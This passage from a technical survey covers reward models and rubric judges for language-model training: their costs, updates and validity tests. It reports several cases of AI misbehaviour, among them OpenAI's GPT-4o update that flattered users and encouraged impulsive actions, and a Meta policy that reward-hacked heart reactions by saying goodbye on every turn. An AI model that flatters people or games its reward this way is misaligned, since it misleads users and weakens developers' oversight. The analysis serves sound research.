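A single score for the whole rubric did just as well on these prompts, which agrees with the results of Gunjal and colleagues. It also needs no regrouping. It was less effective in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The science criteria require actual derivations, and a judge may struggle to check them all at once. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in creative and other writing.

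In medicine, the simpler method of fine-tuning the same model on example answers from the rubric dataset did better than any of these rewards. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and gave about the same coverage as ProRubric, but lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points. Fine-tuning had come last in the table from Gunjal and colleagues, so the result probably depends on the quality of the example answers. A language model scored appropriateness and coverage, so the exact numbers are less certain than the direction of the effect.

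### Adding the criteria one at a time

Another defence is to keep changing the reward, so that the policy has less time to exploit any part of it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. It still scores all the answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so they can be compared fairly.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* starts training with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The judge is a fixed copy of the model from before training, and it compares two answers at a time on one criterion. An answer's reward on that criterion is the share of the other answers it beats.

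The interval of 100 steps comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The policy kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but the overall quality of its stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

On FictionBench, a short-story test judged by GPT-5.2, the full method beat the untrained model in 73.9% of comparisons, while a policy trained with absolute marks on a fixed rubric won 57.5%. The full method dropped the fixed rubric and also replaced absolute marks with pairwise comparisons. The paper's ablations separate these two changes.

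| FictionBench win rate against the untrained model | Absolute marks | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria in sequence | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Pairwise comparison alone accounted for 12 of the 16 points. Introducing the criteria in sequence added 4 points with pairwise comparisons and nothing with absolute marks. Three other random orders of the criteria gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%, so the order may matter more than having a sequence. With absolute marks, randomly dropping criteria raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7%.

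The results on HealthBench showed the opposite pattern. The fixed rubric improved the score by 8.3 points, the sequence with absolute marks by 13.4 and the full method by 14.6. The researchers suggest that health criteria are easier to verify, so an absolute mark is already reliable, whereas a plot is hard to judge without another story to compare it with.

Three professional annotators also compared 500 pairs of stories each and preferred the trained policy's story 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence of real improvement than any judge model's rating. However, the annotators compared the full method only with the untrained model, so their preference doesn't show that the method beats a fixed rubric.

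Pairwise judging takes many more judgements than scoring each answer separately. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so the earlier example with 1,000 prompts and 10 criteria would take 280,000 judgements instead of 80,000. With 32 answers, there would be 496 pairs for each prompt and criterion. A tournament that matches answers with similar records would need far fewer comparisons, but the researchers didn't test one.

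### What trained reward models still do better

A trained reward model takes less compute to run than a judge. In the example with 8,000 answers, it reads about 8 million tokens and writes none, compared with 13.6 million for a judge that marks ten criteria in one call and 85.6 million for one that marks them separately. It can also be much smaller than a good judge. Judging was the longest stage of every training step that Yazdani and colleagues timed. But a reward model needs labels before it can score anything. The rough estimate for labelling HelpSteer2 was $160,000 in wages, so a judge may cost less for a single short training run and more for many long ones.

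A cheaper judge is sometimes nearly as reliable as a more expensive one. In the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90–91% of criteria, nearly as often as the 120-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size, agreed on only 62–68% and wrongly credited about a third of all criteria. A developer can measure a judge's agreement and error rates on a few hundred answers before choosing it.

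There is little evidence on whether judge models with written criteria are more accurate than trained reward models. On RewardBench, the best model trained on HelpSteer2 scored about eight points above GPT-4, but both models are now old, and the benchmark measures agreement with overall preferences, not the ability to apply a rubric. The more recent rubric studies mostly don't compare against trained reward models. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with judges that had no rubric and with fine-tuning, and Yazdani and colleagues compared ways of combining a judge's verdicts. Neither study shows how the same policy would have performed if it had been trained with a reward model built from preferences on the same prompts.

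Trained reward models can learn from people's choices about qualities that nobody has written down, whereas a rubric covers only what its author thought of, even with a better judge. The fall in accuracy and relevance under a strong judge shows the harm that such omissions can do. But reward models also learn things that developers would rather exclude, such as the preference for flattery that Williams found, and these are easy to leave out of a rubric.

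Developers can also train the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions about images. Several leading models marked sample answers against rubrics, and a smaller judge was trained to reproduce their median mark for each criterion. The judge matched these marks on 95.0% of criteria in new examples. That figure measures agreement with the leading models, so the judge will have picked up any mistakes that most of them share.

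They also avoid relying on the judge's opinion where they can. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a time or a number, the judge only extracts the value from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The judge isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. Policies trained this way averaged between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for correct final answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as a complement to automatic checks, since a check on the final answer doesn't assess the reasoning behind it.

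## Keeping the reward up to date

A reward can become less reliable even if nobody changes it, because training changes the answers it scores. Developers also revise their rules, add criteria and replace the base model. A design that makes one of these changes easier can make another harder.

### When the policy's answers change

While training Llama 2, Meta collected new comparisons every week, using answers from its latest chat models. It warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if its training data contains no answers like those the current policy writes. The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the comparisons became harder to label. The average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, and annotators rated more and more pairs as nearly equal. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer in only 54.7%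 of such pairs.

Old comparisons remain useful after the policy has changed. In each of the six training rounds described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data it had, but used mainly the newest batches to train the policy directly with DPO. A reward model probably benefits from older pairs because it still has to penalise mistakes that the current policy seldom makes. Discarding old material had already caused a problem with Llama 2, when a version of the policy trained only on the previous version's answers got worse at rhyming poems. Bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this.

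In each of their three rounds, Dai and colleagues trained new reward and cost models on labelled answers from the current policy. They also trained a unified pair of models on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds.

| Accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, more helpful answer | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Cost model, more harmful answer | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
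| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

The fresh models look better at ranking answers, but the test sets differ. The unified models were tested on pairs from all three rounds, while each round's models were evidently tested only on pairs from their own round. The mixed test may be harder. The safe-or-unsafe task, for example, seems to have become harder after the first round, when the researchers began adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

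A fair comparison would test every model on the same pairs from each round. Testing the first round's models on third-round answers would also show how much accuracy they lose. Neither Meta nor Dai and colleagues seem to have published that figure, so developers have to measure the decline on their own policies.

The researchers had a practical reason to retrain each time. The data for a unified model didn't exist until the end, because they needed the policy from one round to find new weaknesses and write the answers for the next round.

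Preference data can also go out of date faster for some criteria than for others. Once a policy rarely gives unsafe answers, new comparisons on ordinary prompts contain little information about safety. If each criterion has its own dataset, a developer can collect safety labels on adversarial prompts and leave the other labels unchanged. A developer who uses overall labels can add the same prompts, but this changes how often safety decides the label, which may shift the balance between the criteria.

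A judge model has no preference labels that can go out of date, but its rubric can stop being useful. Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer separates good answers from bad ones.

### When a criterion is redefined

Suppose a company has treated exact medicine doses as unsafe and now decides to allow them. Its annotators gave each pair of answers one overall label, rejecting some answers for giving a dose and others for being wrong or badly written. The labels don't record the reason, so the company can't tell which ones depended on the old rule. It can search for prompts about medicines, but annotators must then relabel every pair it finds, considering all the criteria.

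Separate labels for each criterion make the reward easier to update. Dai and colleagues have separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels for the same pairs, so they could replace the harmlessness labels, train a new cost model and keep the reward model. They would also need to check the safety marks on answers marked unsafe if the new rule is looser, or on answers marked safe, which may be a much larger group, if it is stricter.

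Replacing one set of labels works only if the criteria's definitions don't depend on one another. Under NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators consider all the other criteria when they rate helpfulness, so a new definition of correctness would make some helpfulness ratings wrong too.

To update a rubric, the company edits the criterion and checks the judge on some examples. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also need new weights after such a change, but fitting them takes only minutes. Under every design, a policy that has learned the old rule needs further training.

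A developer with a single-score model might try a shortcut and continue training it on new labels for the changed criterion alone. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, measured the side effects of this kind of training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a whole dataset, made a copy for each criterion, and trained each copy further on that criterion's data. They then measured how much accuracy the copies lost on the other criteria:

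$$\text{conflict} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq i}\big(\min(\bar u_{i,s}-u_s,\;0)\big)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of criteria, $u_s$ is the original accuracy on criterion $s$, and $\bar u_{i,s}$ is the accuracy on criterion $s$ after further training on criterion $i$. Improvements count as zero. The result was 85 for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 67 for UltraFeedback. If accuracies are in percentage points, the square roots of these results give typical losses of about 9 and 8 points.

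Further training also had side effects on safety. The model trained on Anthropic's data originally preferred the harmful answer for 46.2% of jailbreak prompts. Further training on helpfulness raised this rate by 6.2 points, and further training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5 points. For the UltraFeedback model, further training on instruction-following raised the rate by 8.5 points according to the paper's table, though its text gives 10.4%.

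This is close to a worst case, because the copies trained on one criterion without any of the other data. Mixing in old examples should reduce the damage. The same researchers used a sampling rule that could help with this. After every 128 training steps, it draws more data from criteria with below-average accuracy and less from the rest. On their own dataset, which they built to limit conflicts, the rule lowered the conflict measure from 14.4 to 11.0.

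### When a criterion is added

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

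OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on them probably added to the problem. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

A new signal can have this effect even if the developer changes none of the existing weights. Suppose the existing reward scores an honest answer 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, while the user-rating model scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If user ratings get a weight of 0.1, the honest answer still wins by 0.2 points, but at a weight of 0.3 the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

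OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the new signal. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company says each change had looked beneficial on its own. Before release, the combined model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it.

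The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a more controlled experiment with a similar signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of answers, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They added this model to existing helpfulness and safety models, which kept their weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy.

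| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains come from live tests with at least a million prompts for each version. The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

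The rise in "bye" is an example of reward hacking. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so training rewarded answers that sounded like an ending. At the higher weight, the policy sometimes produced a goodbye on every turn. The model of heart reactions also tended to penalise justified refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset that penalty. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions that used the new signal.

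Adding the criterion required no new helpfulness or safety labels and no retraining of those two reward models. However, finding a suitable weight took a lot of compute. Han and colleagues report that a policy training run takes 256 H100 GPUs for one to two days, so three runs use between about 18,000 and 37,000 GPU hours.

Adding a criterion takes different work in the other designs. With a multi-output model, a developer can train a new output on top of the frozen body, which leaves the old scores unchanged. This works only if the body already represents the information needed to score the new criterion. Otherwise the developer has to retrain the body, which may change all the scores. With a single-score model, the developer needs new overall verdicts that take the added criterion into account, and the older verdicts won't reflect it.

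Removing a criterion can also take more work than deleting it from the formula. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score training outputs with the creature words higher than those without them.

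The style had its own reward signal, so OpenAI could trace the problem to that signal and remove it. But the habit had spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI suggests that reusing the model's own answers as training data helped it spread. The company filtered that data too, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

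### When the base model is replaced

If a reward model encodes less knowledge than the policy, it can't reliably tell a correct but obscure fact from an invented one, so Meta started Llama 2's reward models from versions of the chat model. A developer that moves to a stronger base model may therefore have to retrain every reward model. It can still reuse both the criterion labels and the overall labels, although they describe the weaker model's answers.

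The combination rule may need work as well. A new reward model may score on a different scale, so the old weights and thresholds may not suit it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, say that weights from searches or additional training often have to be recalibrated for each new dataset. They propose calculating the weights from the ratings:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

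$H_k$ is the entropy of the ratings on criterion $k$, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the formula penalises high entropy. With $\tau = 2$, the paper's setting, criteria with entropies of 1 and 2 get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Across ten safety rules, higher-entropy rules were worse at predicting human preferences, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96 depending on the dataset.

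These weights take almost no time to recalculate after a change, but they reflect how a criterion's ratings are distributed, not how much the criterion matters. If every answer satisfies a criterion, its ratings have zero entropy and it would get the largest weight, even though it can't distinguish between answers. A developer could use the formula as a starting point and then check the resulting choices.

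A new base model is also an opportunity to change the reward design, and Meta seems to have done so more than once. Llama 2 had separate helpfulness and safety reward models. For Llama 3, Meta describes one reward model "covering different capabilities" and mentions no separate safety model in its account of the main training process, though it may have used one elsewhere in its safety work. Meta also dropped the margin from the loss because it helped less as the dataset grew.

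Llama 3's training also used earlier versions of Llama 3 as graders. They rated general answers for accuracy, instruction-following and tone, and code for correctness and style. These ratings often differed from the reward model's scores. When selecting general training examples, Meta kept those that either method rated highly, because combining the two methods found more of the good examples in its tests.

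By July 2025, Han and colleagues at Meta were again using separate models, for helpfulness, safety and heart reactions. In accounts from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI also describes several reward signals, but doesn't say whether they come from separate models, multi-output models or judges. DeepSeek trained R1 with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. These disclosures suggest that large laboratories have continued to combine several rewards, but don't establish which design any of them uses at the end of 2026.

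### A maintenance ledger for four criteria

To see how the costs differ, suppose one developer has 100,000 overall labels and another has 25,000 labels on each of four criteria. A third uses a judge model that marks all four criteria in one call.

| What the developer maintains | Single-score model | Multi-output model | Separate models | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
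| Trained reward models | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Test sets | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Weights | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Thresholds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes to score one answer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 judge call |

The designs determine the numbers of trained models and passes. The other entries assume a weighted sum with one safety threshold. They also assume one test set for each criterion and another with overall verdicts to check the combined reward. Each test set has 1,000 pairs, the number Meta held out from each batch for Llama 2.

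The prices use the earlier illustrative timings and wage, which give $1.24 per label if each criterion is labelled in its own sitting. Each label comes from one person. Redefining a criterion means replacing all its training labels and the labels in both its own test set and the overall test set. A 10% refresh means collecting new test sets and 10,000 new training labels, split evenly among the criteria if they are labelled separately.

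| Change | Single-score model | Multi-output model | Separate models | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition: labels | 101,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 | 2,000 |
| Redefinition: wages | $125,000 | $33,400 | $33,400 | $2,500 |
| Redefinition: training runs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% refresh: labels | 11,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| 10% refresh: wages | $13,600 | $18,600 | $18,600 | $6,200 |
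| 10% refresh: training runs | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Criterion labels cost about $5,000 more at each refresh, because there are four more test sets, but they save about $92,000 when a criterion is redefined. That saving would cover the extra cost of about 18 refreshes.

That advantage shrinks if the developer can find the affected pairs by searching their prompts. If only 20% of the training pairs in each dataset involve the changed rule, the redefinition costs about $26,000 with overall labels and $8,700 with criterion labels, and the saving pays for only three or four refreshes.

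If annotators label each pair on all four criteria in one sitting, 25,000 pairs cost about $41,000, a third of the price of separate sittings. But if one criterion later changes, they have to read all the pairs again to replace a quarter of the labels. This costs about $31,000, three-quarters of the original price.

The ledger leaves out the cost of staff time spent writing guidelines, investigating failures and choosing new weights, which could easily exceed the annotators' wages. Published accounts from Meta, OpenAI and academic groups don't seem to include these costs, or how often the developers redefine a criterion. The ledger also assumes that the designs are equally accurate, although each separate model learns from only a quarter as many labels as the single-score model.

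### What it costs to keep the models running

Labelling is an occasional expense, but every training run uses compute to score answers. Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128 and sampled four answers to each prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, each run produced about 5.1 million answers. A single-score or multi-output model would need one pass per answer, while four separate models would need four, or about 20.5 million passes in total.

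Separate models can differ in size. The Meta team used a model with 70 billion parameters for helpfulness and models with 8 billion each for safety and heart reactions. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of these three models take up 172 GB. Three models with 70 billion parameters each would take up 420 GB, and one multi-output model of that size would take up 140 GB.

Like DeepSeek with R1, the team also gave each criterion its own prompts, so only one model had to score each answer.

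Developers can also use a reward model outside training, to screen new policies before release. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average predicted rate of heart reactions on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the real rate. Developers who use such scores must keep the reward model available and avoid comparing scores from different versions of it.

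### Testing after one part changes

A reward made of several parts needs a version number for the whole combination. The record for each version should include the labels and guidelines, the models, the normalisation statistics, the weights and the thresholds. If a developer keeps three versions of each of four models, there are 81 possible combinations, and test results for one may not apply to another.

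The easiest regression test (a check that a change hasn't damaged something that worked before) is to measure accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. If each criterion has a separate model, the developer needs to retest only the model that changed. But retraining the body of a multi-output model can alter every score, so the developer needs to test all the criteria.

Small losses are hard to detect this way. If the old and new versions rank the answers differently in 10% of 1,000 test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. A one-point fall in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but a three-point fall probably isn't.

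A model can pass this test and still break the combination rule. Suppose a retrained safety model gives every answer a raw score 0.3 points higher than before. It ranks the answers as the old model did, so its accuracy doesn't change. But when the scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, an answer that used to score 0.13 now scores 0.17, and would pass the safety check under a rule like Llama 2's, with a threshold of 0.15. So the developer also needs to compare the old and new scores on a fixed set of answers, and count how often the combined reward now prefers a different answer.

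Some failures appear only after the policy has trained on the new reward. Han and colleagues found the repeated goodbyes by reading the trained policy's answers, and OpenAI missed sycophancy because none of its tests checked for it. A short training run can reveal problems that fixed pairs miss, if people then test the policy for known bad behaviours and read some of its answers. For Llama 2, Meta also added a check that took little extra work. Each new round of labelling included answers from both the new policy and the previous one, so the annotators' ordinary comparisons also showed whether the policy had got worse.

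## Checking what each score measures

A regression test compares a reward with its earlier version, so it can't show whether an output named "correctness" ever measured correctness. People who call a split reward interpretable may mean that the total breaks down into named parts (decomposition), that each part tracks the quality it is named after (validity), or that a person can use the parts to find and fix a fault (actionability). A weighted sum always has decomposition, because developers calculate the total from the parts, but validity and actionability need evidence.

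The paper on ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 outputs, relies on all three. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical score based 40% on helpfulness and 60% on length. A developer who sees this can recognise a bias towards long answers and shift all the weight to helpfulness. This works only if the helpfulness output doesn't also favour longer answers, and most of ArmoRM's outputs rose with verbosity until the researchers corrected them.

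### How a breakdown can help or mislead

Suppose users have complained about curt answers, so a developer trains a policy on the sum of a correctness score and a verbosity score. After some training, the average reward has risen by 0.4. The middle column breaks down this rise by score if the correctness output measures only correctness. The last column shows the same answers scored by a correctness output that also adds 0.5 for their extra length.

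| Change in score | Correctness output is valid | Correctness output also rises with length |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Correctness | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Total | +0.4 | +0.9 |

A single score would show only the rise of 0.4 points. If the separate scores measure what they are meant to, the developer can see that the answers have become longer and less correct, and can drop the verbosity score. The new answers then score 0.3 points below the old ones, so training stops favouring them.

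With the faulty output, both parts seem to have improved. Dropping the verbosity score doesn't help, because the longer, less correct answers still get a reward 0.2 points higher. This breakdown could be worse than a single score if the developer concludes from it that there is nothing to investigate.

### Correlations between outputs

The easiest test of validity uses scores and ratings the developer already has. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard requirements from measurement theory. Measures of the same quality should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than measures of different qualities do (discriminant validity).

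ArmoRM allows an unusually direct check of the first requirement because it has two helpfulness outputs, one trained on human ratings from HelpSteer and the other on GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. The researchers kept them separate because the raters had followed different guidelines. If both outputs measure helpfulness, they should correlate more with each other than either does with the outputs for other qualities.

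To check the second requirement, a developer compares the correlation between two of the model's outputs with the correlation between the human ratings for the same criteria. In HelpSteer2, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, so a model trained on that dataset would match the ratings if its two outputs also correlated at 0.94. But if the ratings correlated at 0.5 and the outputs at 0.9, something such as length or fluency would probably be influencing both outputs more than it influenced the ratings.

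Part of such a gap can come from noise. Independent errors in the ratings lower the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{ratings}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two ratings. If the qualities truly correlate at 0.7 and both reliabilities are 0.6, the ratings will correlate at 0.42, and outputs that correlate at 0.7 would be correct. The halo effect instead raises the correlation between ratings. A model trained on the ratings learns this effect too, so its outputs can match the ratings and still be wrong.

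Judge models can have a halo too, but it is hard to measure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 judges that marked essays, warns that raw correlations between criteria aren't evidence of a halo, because good writers tend to do well on everything. After an adjustment for this, the judges' average halo correlation was 0.26. The figures for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers analysed people alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they included the judges. Halo figures from different studies are therefore not comparable.

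In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar adjustment for a reward model trained on ratings from two language models. The model had five outputs: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. They removed from each output and each rating whatever the other four criteria could predict. Each output still correlated most strongly with its own rating, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.79. The outputs therefore contain some information specific to their criteria, at least as the two language models rated them.

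The choice of raters can decide the result of such a test. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43–0.61 with three experts and 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the difference. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did, so the two groups seem to have applied different standards. A developer who reports that an output agrees with human ratings should say who the raters were.

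### Edits that change one quality

Editing an answer can show what causes a score to change, which a correlation can't. The experimenter makes one quality of the answer worse, leaves the rest alone and scores both versions. If each score measures its intended criterion, introducing factual errors should lower the accuracy score and hardly affect the others.

For ProbeRM, Wang and colleagues took 200 good answers and had a language model write five damaged versions of each, one per criterion. Human reviewers checked and corrected the edits. The table shows the average fall in each output, on a scale from 1 to 5.

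| Quality damaged | Accuracy output | Compliance output | Clarity output | Coverage output | Fidelity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Each edit lowered the matching output more than the other four, and the paper concludes that the five outputs distinguish the five qualities. However, only the clarity output changed more in response to its own edit than to any other. The accuracy output fell by 0.15 when the facts were wrong and by 0.63 when the writing was unclear, so a developer who saw the accuracy score fall would have more reason to suspect unclear writing than factual errors.

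The clarity edits may have done more damage than the others, and dividing each row by its total corrects for this. The output for the damaged quality then accounts for 25% to 33% of the total fall, compared with 20% if all five outputs measured the same thing. By this measure, each output is only slightly specific to its own quality.

The same figures suggest that a policy trained on ProbeRM's reward would gain more from fixing unclear writing than from fixing factual errors. The reward is the average of the five outputs, so the factual errors lowered it by 0.10 points and the unclear writing lowered it by 0.73. In 24 of the 200 answers, the accuracy score went up after the edit that introduced errors. A developer could respond by adding training examples in which a clear answer is wrong.

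Most of the cost of this test comes from checking the edits. At two minutes per edit and the earlier illustrative wage of $16.50 an hour, checking 1,000 edits would take about 33 hours and cost $550.

### Pairs on which the criteria disagree

A developer can also test the outputs without editing anything, by using pairs of answers where human ratings on two criteria favour different answers. Ordinary test pairs reveal little, because the criteria usually agree. In HelpSteer2, a "correctness" output that perfectly copied the helpfulness ratings would score the more correct answer higher in about 89% of all pairs, but in none of the pairs where the two criteria disagree.

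On the conflicting pairs, a valid output should follow its own criterion well over half the time. An output that does so only about 50% of the time doesn't separate the two criteria, and one far below 50% tracks the other criterion. Even a perfect output wouldn't reach 100%, since some of these conflicts are rating errors. Using only pairs with large gaps in the ratings removes many of the errors but leaves fewer pairs. With 200 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

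The harmlessness models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained show why the choice of test pairs matters. The models nearly always preferred a refusal, so their scores measured refusal more than harmlessness, yet they would have scored very well on a safety test made up only of dangerous requests.

### Removing the effect of length

Length deserves its own test because it affects so many scores. A developer can calculate how well an output $o$ predicts the human ratings $c$ once both have been adjusted for length $l$:

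$$r_{oc \cdot l} = \frac{r_{oc} - r_{ol}\,r_{cl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ol}^2)(1-r_{cl}^2)}}$$

Suppose a correctness output correlates at 0.5 with the correctness ratings and at 0.7 with length, and the ratings correlate at 0.6 with length. After adjusting for length, the correlation between the output and the ratings is only 0.14, so length accounts for most of the output's apparent success. If the adjusted correlation had stayed near 0.5, length could not have explained that success.

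A low result doesn't prove that the output is invalid, because correct answers may need more words. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) describes an extreme case from research on attention heads, which are components of a language model. The label and the response length were so closely correlated that removing the effect of length would also have removed the signal under study. The paper recommends collecting different data, such as comparisons between responses of similar length. For a reward model, this means testing the correctness output on pairs that differ in correctness but not in length.

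A developer can also pad an answer by restating what it already says, which should raise the verbosity score and leave the correctness score unchanged. This test is still necessary with ArmoRM's correction for verbosity, because a policy may write answers unlike those the researchers used to calculate the correction. The correction doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for a confident tone.

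### Shuffling the prompts

Helpfulness and correctness depend on what the user asked, so pairing an answer with the wrong prompt should sharply lower both scores but hardly change the verbosity score. If a correctness score stays high with the wrong prompt, it probably measures the answer's style.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired answers from HelpSteer2 with randomly chosen prompts. ArmoRM's helpfulness output fell by 3.6 standard deviations, so it depends on whether the answer fits the prompt. When they replaced every prompt in the first HelpSteer dataset with one generic instruction, the correlation across prompts between a model's average score and the average human rating fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

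Random prompts are an easy test because most answers are obviously off topic for them. The researchers also paired a polite stock reply with each original prompt and with three related prompts. The reply is equally useless for all four, so the original prompt should score highest about 25% of the time. It did for four of the six main models, but the figures for the other two were 43% and 47%. Those two models evidently score some prompts higher than others, whatever the answer.

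A reward model's scores can depend on the prompt, so comparing averages from different sets of prompts is risky. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores, while the human ratings hardly varied between prompts. If a developer tracks a correctness score during training and the prompts change halfway through, the average may change even if the policy has not. Using the same prompts throughout avoids this.

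Three of the six models had several outputs, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested only the helpfulness output of each. Their results don't show whether outputs for correctness or coherence would pass.

### Neurons that serve both criteria

These tests examine only the scores, but Tanwar and Atanasova also examined the neurons inside their small single-score models. Of the neurons that were among the most active in either the helpfulness or the harmlessness model, about half were among the most active in both. Neurons drawn at random in the same proportions from each layer would have overlapped by only 30%.

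They next silenced groups of neurons in the model trained on both kinds of data. Silencing the shared neurons lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Silencing neurons that appeared on only one list lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Group size may explain part of this difference, since an overlap of 50% would make the shared group twice as large as either of the other groups.

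To find out what the shared neurons do, the researchers copied their activity into the mixed model, first from the helpfulness model and then from the harmlessness model. Each task scored +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. So on these tasks, copying the shared neurons' activity from one model usually raised accuracy, while copying it from the other lowered it. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, too close to zero to show a consistent conflict.

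Tanwar and Atanasova did not train multi-output models, so the implications of their work for such models are uncertain. Because each output has its own weights, the same neurons can raise one output and lower another, so sharing neurons doesn't necessarily make either output inaccurate. But an edit that changes the activity of shared neurons can change several outputs at once, which may have happened when ProbeRM scored the unclear answers.

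Using separate models may not avoid the problem. The 50% overlap was between two separately trained models, which suggests that models with the same starting point rely on many of the same features even when their labels differ. If length is one of those features, both scores could reward it.

### Explaining a single score afterwards

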